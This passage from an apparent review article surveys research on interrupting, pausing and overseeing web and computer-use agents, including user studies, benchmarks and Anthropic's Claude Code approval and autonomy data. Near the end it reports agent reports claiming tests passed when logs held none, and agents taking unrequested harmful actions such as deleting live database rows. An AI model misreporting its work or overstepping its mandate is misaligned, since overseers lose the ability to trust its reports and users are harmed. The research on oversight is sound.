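Corrections changed the number of actions less than the amount of text the models generated. An addition made the average run up to one action shorter or up to 0.8 actions longer, depending on the model, but Haiku generated about 1,700 more tokens (word fragments) per task, a 44% increase. After a retraction, every model needed fewer actions, and Opus needed 12 instead of 20, probably because an agent with an unnecessary requirement spends many actions looking for something that isn't there.

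In one to five of the 165 addition tasks, depending on the model, the agent succeeded when given only the incomplete request but failed when a message later added the missing detail. In the four cases where this happened to Sonnet, it took almost 22 more actions on average before failing.

Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived. Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and in 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. They conclude that large models can build on earlier work, whereas smaller ones do worse the later the correction arrives. The evidence for the smaller models is doubtful, because the paper's table gives Haiku and DeepSeek identical results on each website for three of the four positions, presumably through a copying error in one of the two rows.

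### Why a changed website makes correction harder

In one InterruptBench task, the user wants to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent has already entered the city centre as the starting point and requested a route when the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland, a local art museum. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message and still report times for the old route, because the "From" field had not changed. In the successful run, it replaced the starting point and had the map recalculate the route before answering.

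In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models working on mathematics and programming problems and gave them new information. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the information came late. Most of the errors arose because the models failed to check the new information and work it into their reasoning. Adding brief guidance to the prompt eliminated the drop on the easier mathematics problems.

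If such guidance doesn't help, the user can discard the reasoning and ask the corrected question afresh, which takes only time and computing. But restarting a web agent does not undo its changes to the website. If the agent has already put size 24 in the basket, restarting with the correct size may leave the buyer with two pairs. The agent has to find and correct whatever on the site still reflects the old request.

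This explains why web agents have more to repair, but neither study measures the difference. The researchers tested different models on different tasks, so the 54% success rate on websites can't be compared with the 60% fall in accuracy on reasoning problems. InterruptBench may understate the difficulty of real interruptions, because Zou and colleagues designed its messages to add information without invalidating earlier progress. They did not test cases where a user wants the agent to undo something.

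### Watching the screen while the agent thinks

A page can also change without any message from the user. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.5 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its action in OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. An ordinary agent doesn't see anything that happens during this gap.

Su and colleagues built NightWatch to cover it. A second model, with 0.8 billion parameters and therefore tiny by current standards, monitors ten frames per second and answers fixed questions about the screen, such as whether a new dialog has appeared. The harness compares the answers with fixed thresholds and can intervene in three ways:

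- It cancels the agent's response while the model is still generating it, if a dialog, an error or a different page has appeared.
- It discards a finished action just before sending it, if the target has gone, changed or become covered.
- It takes the next screenshot as soon as the page has settled, instead of after a fixed wait.

In every case the trigger is the screen and not a person.

In one test, the agent had to click the cyan square in a colour-matching game. It took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and by then the squares had rotated, so the click would have landed on orange. The small model estimated a 97% probability that the target had gone, above the 80% threshold, so the harness discarded the click and gave the agent a new screenshot. The agent's next click solved the task.

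#### Success and speed

The researchers compared NightWatch with the usual loop, in which the agent waits a fixed time after each action. They ran each task three times with two agent models, using 100 tasks from OSWorld and 49 from DynaCU-Bench, whose pages change while the agent works.

| Tasks and agent model | Success with the usual loop | Success with NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 66.3% | 68.0% |
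| OSWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 56.3% | 58.7% |
| DynaCU-Bench, MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 39.5% | 44.2% |
| DynaCU-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B | 34.7% | 34.7% |

NightWatch's largest gain, 4.7 points, could be chance. When the researchers rebuilt the usual two-second wait in their own software and ran DynaCU-Bench again, the success rate was 33.3% instead of 39.5%. That 6.2-point difference between two versions of the same method is larger than NightWatch's gain over the first version.

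The time savings are better supported. On OSWorld, the average task took 8% less time with MiMo and 11% less with Qwen, mainly because the agent no longer waited for pages that were already finished.

The discarded clicks matter more to someone interested in stopping an agent. On DynaCU-Bench, 3.6% of NightWatch's clicks and other targeted actions went to a spot that had changed since the screenshot. The share rose to 15.9% when the researchers switched off only the discarding. The screen changes much less in ordinary desktop programs. On OSWorld with MiMo, the share was 1.2% with the usual loop and 0.8% with NightWatch, which discarded about one action in every 33 tasks.

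NightWatch cannot help when the page changes faster than the agent can respond. In 21 of the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, MiMo failed every time, with or without NightWatch. The agent took about nine seconds to generate each action in these tasks, so even a new attempt was often out of date by the time it was ready.

#### False alarms and cost

Su and colleagues do not report how often NightWatch cancelled a response or discarded an action needlessly. Such false alarms appear to have added little time on OSWorld, where all cancelled and discarded responses together, justified or not, took up 2.5 seconds per task with MiMo and 4.5 seconds with Qwen, out of more than ten minutes. Across both benchmarks, NightWatch failed all three runs of only one task that the usual loop solved every time. The researchers also tested the third intervention's settings on recorded screens, where the small model classified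 an unfinished page as ready at one of 201 moments.

PUSV, an earlier and cruder check, shows how false alarms can do harm. It compares pixels before each click and cannot distinguish a harmless dashboard refresh from a change that matters. On OSWorld with MiMo, it wasted 15 seconds of generated responses per task. On DynaCU-Bench, agents using it succeeded less often than agents using the usual loop, with both models.

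NightWatch slightly raised the cost of the agent model, from 2.10 to 2.16 cents per OSWorld task with MiMo. This excludes the small model, which ran on its own data-centre graphics card. Running it may be cheap on a shared server, but a user running an agent at home would need a suitable card or a remote service that receives a constant stream of their screen.

#### What a stop button could use

A stop button could use NightWatch's first two interventions directly, triggered by the user's press instead of the small model's answers. In the colour game, stopping the agent at any time during the 5.8 seconds would have prevented the click, although the user would not yet have known which square the agent would choose.

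NightWatch also removes a cancelled response from the agent's history, so the model does not later continue a partial action left there.

NightWatch's behavior after an interruption would have to change to support a user's stop. After cancelling a response, NightWatch immediately restarts the step from a new screenshot, whereas a stopped agent must wait for the user. On DynaCU-Bench, the agent also receives an error message after a discarded action, with the advice "Try a different action." After a user's stop, both that advice and a report that the action had failed would be misleading. NightWatch allows at most two cancellations and two discards per step to prevent a constantly changing page from delaying the agent forever, but a user's stop must work every time.

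The third intervention could help after a pause, by keeping the agent from resuming until the page has settled.

### A pause that comes from the user

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a research system in which the user can pause the agent and edit the task. The pause takes effect at the end of the current step. The system numbers each version of the task so that it can discard actions the model was still generating when the user made the edit. For example, if a buyer pauses during version 4 and corrects an item's size, creating version 5, the system discards any click chosen under version 4 that arrives afterwards.

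In an automated test with GPT-5.6 Sol, TaskVM passed in all 36 tasks the check that pause and stop commands take effect immediately. Many of those tasks may not have included a pause, however, because only one of the twelve task types is named for interruptions. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that received the user's interventions as chat messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. TaskVM took about nine minutes per task, compared with four for the chat-based agent, because it keeps checking the screen to verify what has changed.

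The same test covered returning to an earlier state at the user's request. TaskVM did this in four of six trials. The two comparison agents had no command for it and failed in all eight of their trials.

### Resuming after something has changed

None of these benchmarks has a person take over the page, change it and hand it back. The closest test with detailed results is in *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The researchers returned to a point partway through successful runs and let a model make mistakes from there. The agent then had a few steps to restore the earlier state. The researchers checked the result by comparing the screen with the original and replaying the rest of the successful run. If the replay no longer completed the task, the agent had missed something, perhaps a setting not visible on the screen.

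Agents rarely recovered without an instruction to do so. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest openly available model in the test, restored the earlier state in less than 1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also did poorly. When the researchers told the agents to go back and showed them the target screen, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. After a takeover, a user may therefore get better results by describing what the page should look like than by telling the agent to continue.

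Some agents made new mistakes because they had not fully recovered from the interruption. One agent was changing a document's font and scrolled as if the font list were still open, although a terminal window now covered it. An agent could make the same mistake after a user hands back control if it relies on its memory of the page instead of the new screenshot.

Bang and colleagues tested whether agents can remove unwanted changes, but a person who takes over usually makes changes the agent should keep. For example, if a buyer takes over and corrects a shoe size to 42, an agent that restores the earlier basket brings back the wrong size.

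In *Plover* (2026), a person intervenes by editing the agent's plan rather than the page. Yang and colleagues report that one of the system's creators corrected 26 failed runs and improved 23 of them. They present this as an upper limit because ordinary users know the system less well.

Two other experiments change a page just after the agent has read it. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a code on the page changes from 5858 to 2860 while the agent is reasoning, and the agent still types 5858. In another task, a banner appears after two seconds and can push the "Continue" button away from where the agent has chosen to click. In comparison runs, the banner appears after 14 seconds, when the agent has normally already clicked. *EnvOS* (2026) similarly makes the change only after the agent has received the old value. Researchers could test a handback the same way, by having a person correct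 the shoe size after the agent's last screenshot and then checking which size the agent ordered.

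## Studies of people supervising web agents

In an experiment with 400 web tasks, people carried out about one action in six themselves and left the rest to the agent. They stepped in to correct mistakes, to apply preferences they had not stated and to get past pages the agent could not handle. Other experiments found that well-chosen pauses and clearer status displays helped people get the result they wanted, but people often missed errors that were not marked on the screen. Most of the figures come from groups of 10 to 36 people.

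### When people step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CowCorpus, a dataset of people sharing web tasks with an agent. Twenty participants each completed 20 tasks with CowPilot, an open-source browser agent. Ten tasks, such as comparing the mileage of two used BMWs, were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. CowPilot highlights each action before carrying it out, and the user can let it proceed, pause it or take over.

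The researchers count an unbroken run of the person's actions as one intervention. Suppose the agent takes six actions towards the shoe order, the buyer takes two to correct the size, the agent takes four more, and the buyer takes the last three, including the payment. The buyer has intervened twice in 15 actions. Four measures describe this behaviour:

- Intervention frequency is the number of interventions divided by all actions, here 2/15, or 13%.
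- Intervention intensity is the number of the person's actions divided by the number of the agent's, here 5/10, or 50%.
- Intervention position is the average place of the person's actions within the task, on a scale that ends at 1. Here it is 0.76, so the buyer acted fairly late.
- Handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent acts again, here 1/2, or 50%.

A user can have a low handback rate without distrusting the agent. The buyer's second intervention lowers their rate even though nothing remained to hand back after the payment. Users of Claude in Chrome, which is not allowed to make purchases, would have low rates on many shopping tasks for the same reason.

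The table shows the averages per task.

| Tasks | Agent's actions | Person's actions | Intervention intensity | Agent's time | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 7.1 | 1.6 | 21.6% | 93 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Chosen by the participant | 6.1 | 0.9 | 16.1% | 72 seconds | 14 seconds |

The paper is inconsistent about the total number of human actions. Its text gives 1,476, but the averages imply about 500 (200 × 1.6 + 200 × 0.9). The lower figure is more plausible because it fits the reported intensities, whereas 1,476 human actions and the 2,748 agent actions given in the text would make the intensity 54%.

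#### Reasons for stepping in

Participants often stepped in because the agent had made an error, such as choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for a product. Sometimes the agent kept repeating the same useless action, and the participant took a few steps so that it could continue.

Participants also stepped in when the agent's choices did not match their preferences. The agent might ignore a stated limit, such as shoes under 100 dollars. Some participants realized only while watching that they had left out a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted.

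Participants also helped the agent with difficult pages, including those with drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs. Some took control before anything went wrong because they feared a mistake they could not undo. A better model could make fewer errors and handle more pages, but it would still lack information about preferences the user had never expressed.

#### Four patterns

An algorithm sorted the participants into four groups according to the four measures.

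| Group | How often they stepped in | When | Whether they handed back control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many actions | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Hands-off | Almost never | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |

The groups describe these 20 people and may not be general types of user. The researchers set the number of groups at four, and the algorithm would have produced four even if behaviour varied smoothly from person to person. The groups are also small, with an average of five people each.

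Participants probably intervened more than they would at home, because the researchers had asked them to work with the agent and CowPilot showed them each action in advance. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model, so users might have less to correct with a current agent. Participants could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the data may be missing some runs in which supervision went badly.

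Most of the tasks also had little at stake. About 58% of the tasks participants chose themselves involved only looking up information. Participants in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) used agents for tasks with more obvious commit points, including food orders, ticket bookings and online purchases.

### Predicting when a user will step in

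An agent that could predict when its user would step in could pause just beforehand. Huq and colleagues trained two openly available models to make this prediction before each of the agent's actions. They left out the hands-off group, whose data contained no interventions.

In the test, users intervened at 37 of 251 points. The published rates imply that the better model, a version of Gemma, predicted 16 interventions, eight of them correctly, and missed 29. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, correctly predicted 16 interventions but raised 59 false alarms.

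The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4%, meaning percentage points above the same models' very poor performance before training. Gemma rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, but a program that never predicted an intervention would also have been right 85.3% of the time, because users usually let the agent continue.

The researchers then built PlowPilot by adding such predictions to CowPilot. It prompts the user for input only when it predicts an intervention. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of CowPilot.

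Huq and colleagues describe this as a rise in usefulness, but the figure combines six questions, including how much control users felt they had and whether they finished faster than they would have alone. The average for the speed question rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

The comparison is weak because only four of the 16 participants were in the original study, and the other 12 had never used CowPilot. The researchers had invited all 20 original participants, and those who came back may have liked the agent more than those who did not. The ratings also don't measure whether PlowPilot's users caught more errors.

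### Pausing for choices that belong to the user

Users cannot intervene in a choice they do not know about. Blind users often face this problem because most agents assume that the user can see the page. In *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four blind or low-vision people used an open-source browser agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 feasible tasks but completed only 189 of them correctly.

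In 182 of the others, the agent made a choice that the user had left open, either because the request lacked a necessary detail, such as a travel date, or because several options fitted equally well. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent chose one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours. Participants interviewed about such cases said that in 95% of them they had not realised there was a choice.

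The researchers built Morae to pause at these points. Before each action, the model checks whether the request is incomplete or several options would satisfy it. If so, it gathers enough information for the user to decide, then pauses and presents the options as buttons or form fields that work with a screen reader. The shoe buyer's agent would search for grey shoes and sort them by price before pausing to show two equally cheap pairs.

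Peng and colleagues tested Morae and OpenAI's Operator on 256 tasks from the field study. Half required a pause at a particular point, and the other half required none.

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that required a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success on tasks that required no pause | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Share of required pauses made at the right point | 69.8% | 59.1% |
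| Share of pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |

Morae found more of the moments that called for a decision, but about four in ten of its pauses were premature or unnecessary. It did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no decision. A simpler version, given only three examples and an instruction to pause when the user's preference was unclear, made 18.6% of the required pauses. Users and developers who rely on such an instruction may therefore get far fewer questions than they expect.

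Ten other blind or low-vision people then used three agents on a shop's website, Google Calendar and Google Docs. They completed an average of 5.5 of nine tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the agent from the field study. They also made more choices that matched their preferences when using Morae. But a task took 129 seconds with Morae, compared with 87 seconds with Operator.

The agents also differed in accessibility. Morae confirmed each action with a sound, whereas Operator showed a remote browser as a stream of images that a screen reader could not read. Some of Morae's advantage may therefore come from this difference rather than its pauses. One participant was comfortable letting the agent continue alone but expected that other blind users might want more pauses, and suggested letting each person set how often the agent pauses.

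### Shared control and approvals in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a research agent from Microsoft whose browser sits beside the chat. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts and pause the agent at any time. The user takes over by acting directly in the browser and hands control back by sending a message in the chat.

Magentic-UI checks in two stages whether an action needs approval. Developers first label each type of action, so that uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. A click might be harmless or irreversible, so a second model evaluates whether it needs approval.

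Twelve people tried the system for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and calculating whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. They rated its usability at 74.6 out of 100, although only five said they would like to use it frequently.

Participants disagreed about how often the agent should ask for approval. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to the basket, while two preferred more approvals than were strictly needed. Four supported approvals for payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had requested themselves. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no that would let them redirect the agent.

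Some participants noticed a problem but did not intervene. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the result. Another accepted five recipes after noticing that there should have been six. Counts of interventions therefore understate how many errors people notice, especially when a mistake has minor consequences for them.

The study by Mozannar and colleagues shows what participants liked, but it can't show whether approvals prevented mistakes because it did not compare versions with and without them. Several participants wanted to run tasks in the background, and one said constantly watching the agent would defeat the purpose of having one.

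### Supervising an agent while doing other work

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent should keep a busy user informed. Their system, also called Sidekick, adds a small window that stays visible over other programs. The window shows a one-sentence summary, a miniature screenshot and a colour. The colour is green while the work goes well, yellow after more than three failed actions in a row, orange after more than six, and red after more than eight, when Sidekick also pauses the agent.

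When the user returns to the agent's window, the agent waits while Sidekick replays what happened, with a spoken explanation. If the user stays to watch, Sidekick marks each click on the screen and reads the agent's reasoning aloud.

In the experiment, 30 people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had instructed the agent to fill each column of 16 scores and then introduce two errors. A session lasted eight minutes and included up to three columns. Each correct score earned three points and each wrong one lost 12, so checking was worthwhile. Everyone used each of three versions of the system twice: an ordinary chat, a chat with a small text window, and Sidekick.

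| Average per session | Chat only | Text window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet errors | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet points | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total points, including arithmetic | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

Sidekick roughly halved the errors compared with the chat, and participants did no worse at arithmetic. They did not check the agent significantly more often or for longer, so they probably learned more each time they looked. Sidekick's advantage over the chat in total points could still be due to chance.

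The text window did not help. Its colour never changed, and one participant said that this made everything seem fine. Others overlooked the text while calculating. If a display looks the same whether the agent is succeeding or failing, users may assume that all is well when it isn't.

It is unclear which part of Sidekick caused the difference. In interviews, 21 participants praised the colours, but two isolated wrong scores might not have produced enough consecutive failures to turn the window yellow. Participants may have noticed these errors in the replay instead.

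A participant could correct a wrong spreadsheet score minutes later and lose nothing. The lower error count shows that people repaired more mistakes, not that they stopped the agent before a commit point. Participants also rated Sidekick best for noticing errors in time, but this is their own impression.

Without a replay, a returning user may have only the agent's report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares reports with action logs from 5,115 programming sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A useful summary has to leave out a lot, but some reports also claimed that all tests had passed when the log contained no test. Someone buying shoes through a web agent would similarly have reason to check the size in the basket, even if the agent reports having checked it.

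### Whether people notice an error in time

None of these experiments directly tested how many people would stop a browser agent's mistake before the commit point. They do show how easily people miss mistakes, even when they have time to look.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of a computer-use agent. With the usual display, a long list of actions and summaries, participants missed small errors that had important consequences. A new display helped participants find errors faster, but it was tested on question-answering tasks, where an error leads to a wrong answer rather than, for example, a mistaken purchase.

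The most detailed figures concern a programming agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people received code that sometimes contained a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

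People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, versus 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Careful checking can therefore take far longer than the seconds between a visible mistake and a click on "Place order".

Participants improved after they saw the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although practice may explain part of the increase. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group contained six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

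An order for shoes in the wrong size resembles a hidden defect, because the shop accepts it without an error message. But size 24 is much easier to recognise as wrong than a faulty line of code, so the 39% figure does not apply to shopping. The finding about confidence may well apply, since people can feel sure after checking the wrong thing, such as the colour.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines how people supervise agents on websites designed to steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. Human oversight helped avoid these manipulations, but people focused on the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the manipulation around it. If the agent adds shoes to a basket that already contains an unwanted insurance policy, a supervisor following the agent's clicks may overlook the policy.

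Participants in that study tended to accept the agent's choices without much thought until it asked them something. When it asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, they almost always examined the action and approved it. This suggests a confirmation can bring back a person's attention at the right moment. The result does not show how many participants would have recognised and refused a wrong order.

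### Approval fatigue

As people answer more confirmation requests, they may examine them less carefully, until they hardly examine them at all. This is called approval fatigue. The closest controlled evidence is Anthropic's study of a programming tool, in which paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after answering many requests.

The studies of browser agents discussed here did not measure such a decline. Participants in the Magentic-UI study found some approvals unnecessary, which might make them less attentive later, but Mozannar and colleagues did not plant a harmful action to test whether participants would approve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It draws on research into attention and automation and reports no experiment with browser agents.

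Researchers could measure approval fatigue by giving two groups the same shopping tasks, but asking one group for five confirmations and the other for 50. If the last request in both groups contained the wrong shoe size, comparing how often each group refused it would show the effect of the extra requests.

Even that experiment could mislead if it took place in a laboratory. Participants may read more carefully because they know a researcher is watching, and an hour is short compared with months of daily use. But they might also approve the wrong shoes more readily than a real buyer would, because they don't have to pay for them or return them.

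## Usage records from deployed agents

Anthropic's usage records for Claude Code show that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than new users do, and interrupt it more often. Claude Code is a programming agent, so the records don't show what people do when an agent shops online. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity do not appear to have published comparable figures for their browser or computer-use products.

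### What Anthropic counted

The figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but when other companies build agents on Claude, it cannot reliably tell which actions belong to the same task. For those agents, it therefore analysed a sample of 998,481 individual actions.

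Anthropic divides Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question or the user interrupts, so it can contain many steps. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Anthropic's researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they used Claude to judge how complex each task was and why people interrupted. They checked its judgements against internal data where they could.

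Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Both comparisons cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

Anthropic attributes the two increases to a change in strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring" and suggests that experienced users may have a better sense of when to intervene.

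### Whether experienced users supervise better

Interruptions could also rise without any improvement in supervision. Auto-approve removes the requests that users could refuse under manual approval, so a user who objects to an action has to interrupt the agent instead.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose experience changes only how often people choose auto-approve, and both kinds of session have equally many turns. To produce the published rates, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns under auto-approve and 1% of turns otherwise:

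0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5% for new users

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9% for experienced users

That gap is large but not implausible. Anthropic has reported elsewhere that users refuse about 7% of permission prompts. If a turn contained three prompts and users refused each one independently at that rate, they would refuse at least one in about 20% of turns (1 − 0.93^3). If all those refusals became interruptions under auto-approve, the change of setting could account for nearly the whole rise.

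In practice, some would not, because a user who isn't prompted may not notice the action. The number of prompts in a typical turn is also a guess. Anthropic could test the explanation by publishing separate interruption rates for sessions with and without auto-approve.

Longer turns would have a similar effect. A user with a 1% chance of interrupting in any given minute would interrupt 4.9% of five-minute turns and 8.6% of nine-minute turns, despite being equally attentive in both. Anthropic gives turn lengths only for all users together, so it is unclear whether experienced users have longer turns.

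Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Its records support this explanation, since people interrupted more often on complex tasks.

The experienced users may also have differed from most newcomers when they started. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the study's publication on 18 February must have averaged about five or more sessions a day. Most newcomers probably never use a programming agent that heavily, and those who do may have preferred auto-approve from their first week. To show that experience changes people's habits, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time.

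The reasons for interrupting are mixed as well. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common were:

- providing missing technical context or corrections (32%)
- Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%)
- having received enough help to continue alone (7%)
- wanting to take the next step personally, such as testing the code (7%)
- changing the requirements (5%).

Only the largest group clearly includes people catching mistakes, and it also includes people supplying information they had left out.

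An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment. But experienced users let roughly 91% of turns run without interrupting, and interruption records can't establish whether they were watching during those turns. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they probably intervened less because Claude needed less help. To compare how well different groups of users supervise agents, researchers would need to know what share of harmful actions each group stopped in time.

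### When Claude stops itself

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. According to the study's list of main findings, which Kostov reproduces in the forum post *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Claude stopped for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The body of the study reports a different but compatible result, that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

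Only 11% of these stops were confirmations, in which Claude sought approval for an action. In 35% it offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it requested missing credentials or access, much as a browser agent asks the user to take over at a login page.

Anthropic advises interpreting these stops with caution because Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and some of the questions may come from product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan before it starts.

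### How many permission prompts people accept

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). In August, Anthropic gave the figure as 97% without explaining the difference. The increase could reflect different users or a different period, so it does not show that people have become less careful.

Anthropic concludes that many users click through the prompts by reflex. That may be right, but the acceptance rate alone is not enough evidence for it. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 prompts, 70 of them for harmful actions, and each user accepts 93%. If one reads every prompt and refuses exactly the 70 harmful actions, while the other refuses 70 prompts at random, the second user will stop only about five harmful actions on average.

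The right acceptance rate depends on how often the agent proposes something harmful, which is unknown. If only one prompt in 1,000 were for a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of prompts, and a user who accepted 97% would be refusing too many.

OpenAI says that auto-review, the automatic check in Codex, approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, and that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with it than in manual mode. Fatigue cannot explain the approval rate, because the reviewer is a model, but the rate doesn't show that the model's decisions are right either.

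Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users are therefore willing to say no, but a plan gives them more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, but they have little reason to reject a prompt to run a routine test.

Planting a dangerous command among ordinary prompts gives better evidence of inattention, because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic's paid testers mostly approved such commands, and did so more often after many prompts. Response times would also help, since someone who accepts a long command in a third of a second has probably not read it.

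Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run practically anything, such as any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The acceptance rate excludes actions that run without a prompt, so it covers a shrinking share of what the agent does.

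### Anthropic's case against approving every action

In February, Anthropic argued that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It said rules should instead focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. It also recommended that developers give users a trustworthy view of the agent's work and simple ways to redirect it.

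Among other companies' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a similar pattern in Claude Code sessions at other companies. The user was active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. This is partly a result of the method, because Jellyfish ends a turn whenever the user does something, so a turn can become long only if the user leaves the agent alone. The data also do not show whether a user was interrupting the agent or giving it more information.

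For its August account, Anthropic had a model grade the damage in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, where a classifier checks actions in the user's place, the share was 2.4%.

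The comparison supports Anthropic's view that manual approval can be the weaker protection, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share there looks smaller even if harm is just as common. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

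Auto mode also differs from the full auto-approve setting in the February study, which predates auto mode and let Claude run without any manual approval. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, so the evidence for it doesn't show that removing approval altogether is safe. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who already review every action carefully.

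The argument is also consistent with asking the user at a few important moments. The shoe buyer would gain little from approving 30 clicks, but a single question before the order would let them catch a wrong size. Requiring confirmation only for payments would avoid most of the friction Anthropic describes.

### What carries over to websites

Programmers can usually run an agent's code, compare it with the previous version and review it before anyone else uses it. Anthropic calls software "unusually amenable" to this kind of supervision and expects people to change their habits more slowly, or differently, where checking the result takes more expertise. A shoe order is easy to check but harder to undo than a bad edit, which a programmer can often reverse by restoring the old file. A buyer who interrupts a minute after the order has to ask the shop to cancel it.

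Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's wider sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of that sample was software engineering. On a website, the share can be low even when every purchase includes an action that is hard to reverse. For example, if buying shoes takes 30 clicks and only the one that places the order is hard to reverse, that is about 3% of the clicks.

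Programmers also get far more practice. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. A shopper who gives an agent two errands a month would need over 30 years to reach 750 sessions, so most users of browser agents may remain beginners by the standard of the February study.

The shift from refusals to interruptions could also occur in a browser. If a user of Claude in Chrome switches from manual to automatic approval, they would have to interrupt Claude to stop a click they would previously have denied.

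Different default settings make usage records harder to compare. During the February study, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the setting, so auto-approve was a choice. In Claude in Chrome, automatic approval is on by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026). If most people use it, they may simply never have opened the settings. The same problem will affect new Claude Code figures, because auto mode became the default on most of its subscription plans in August.

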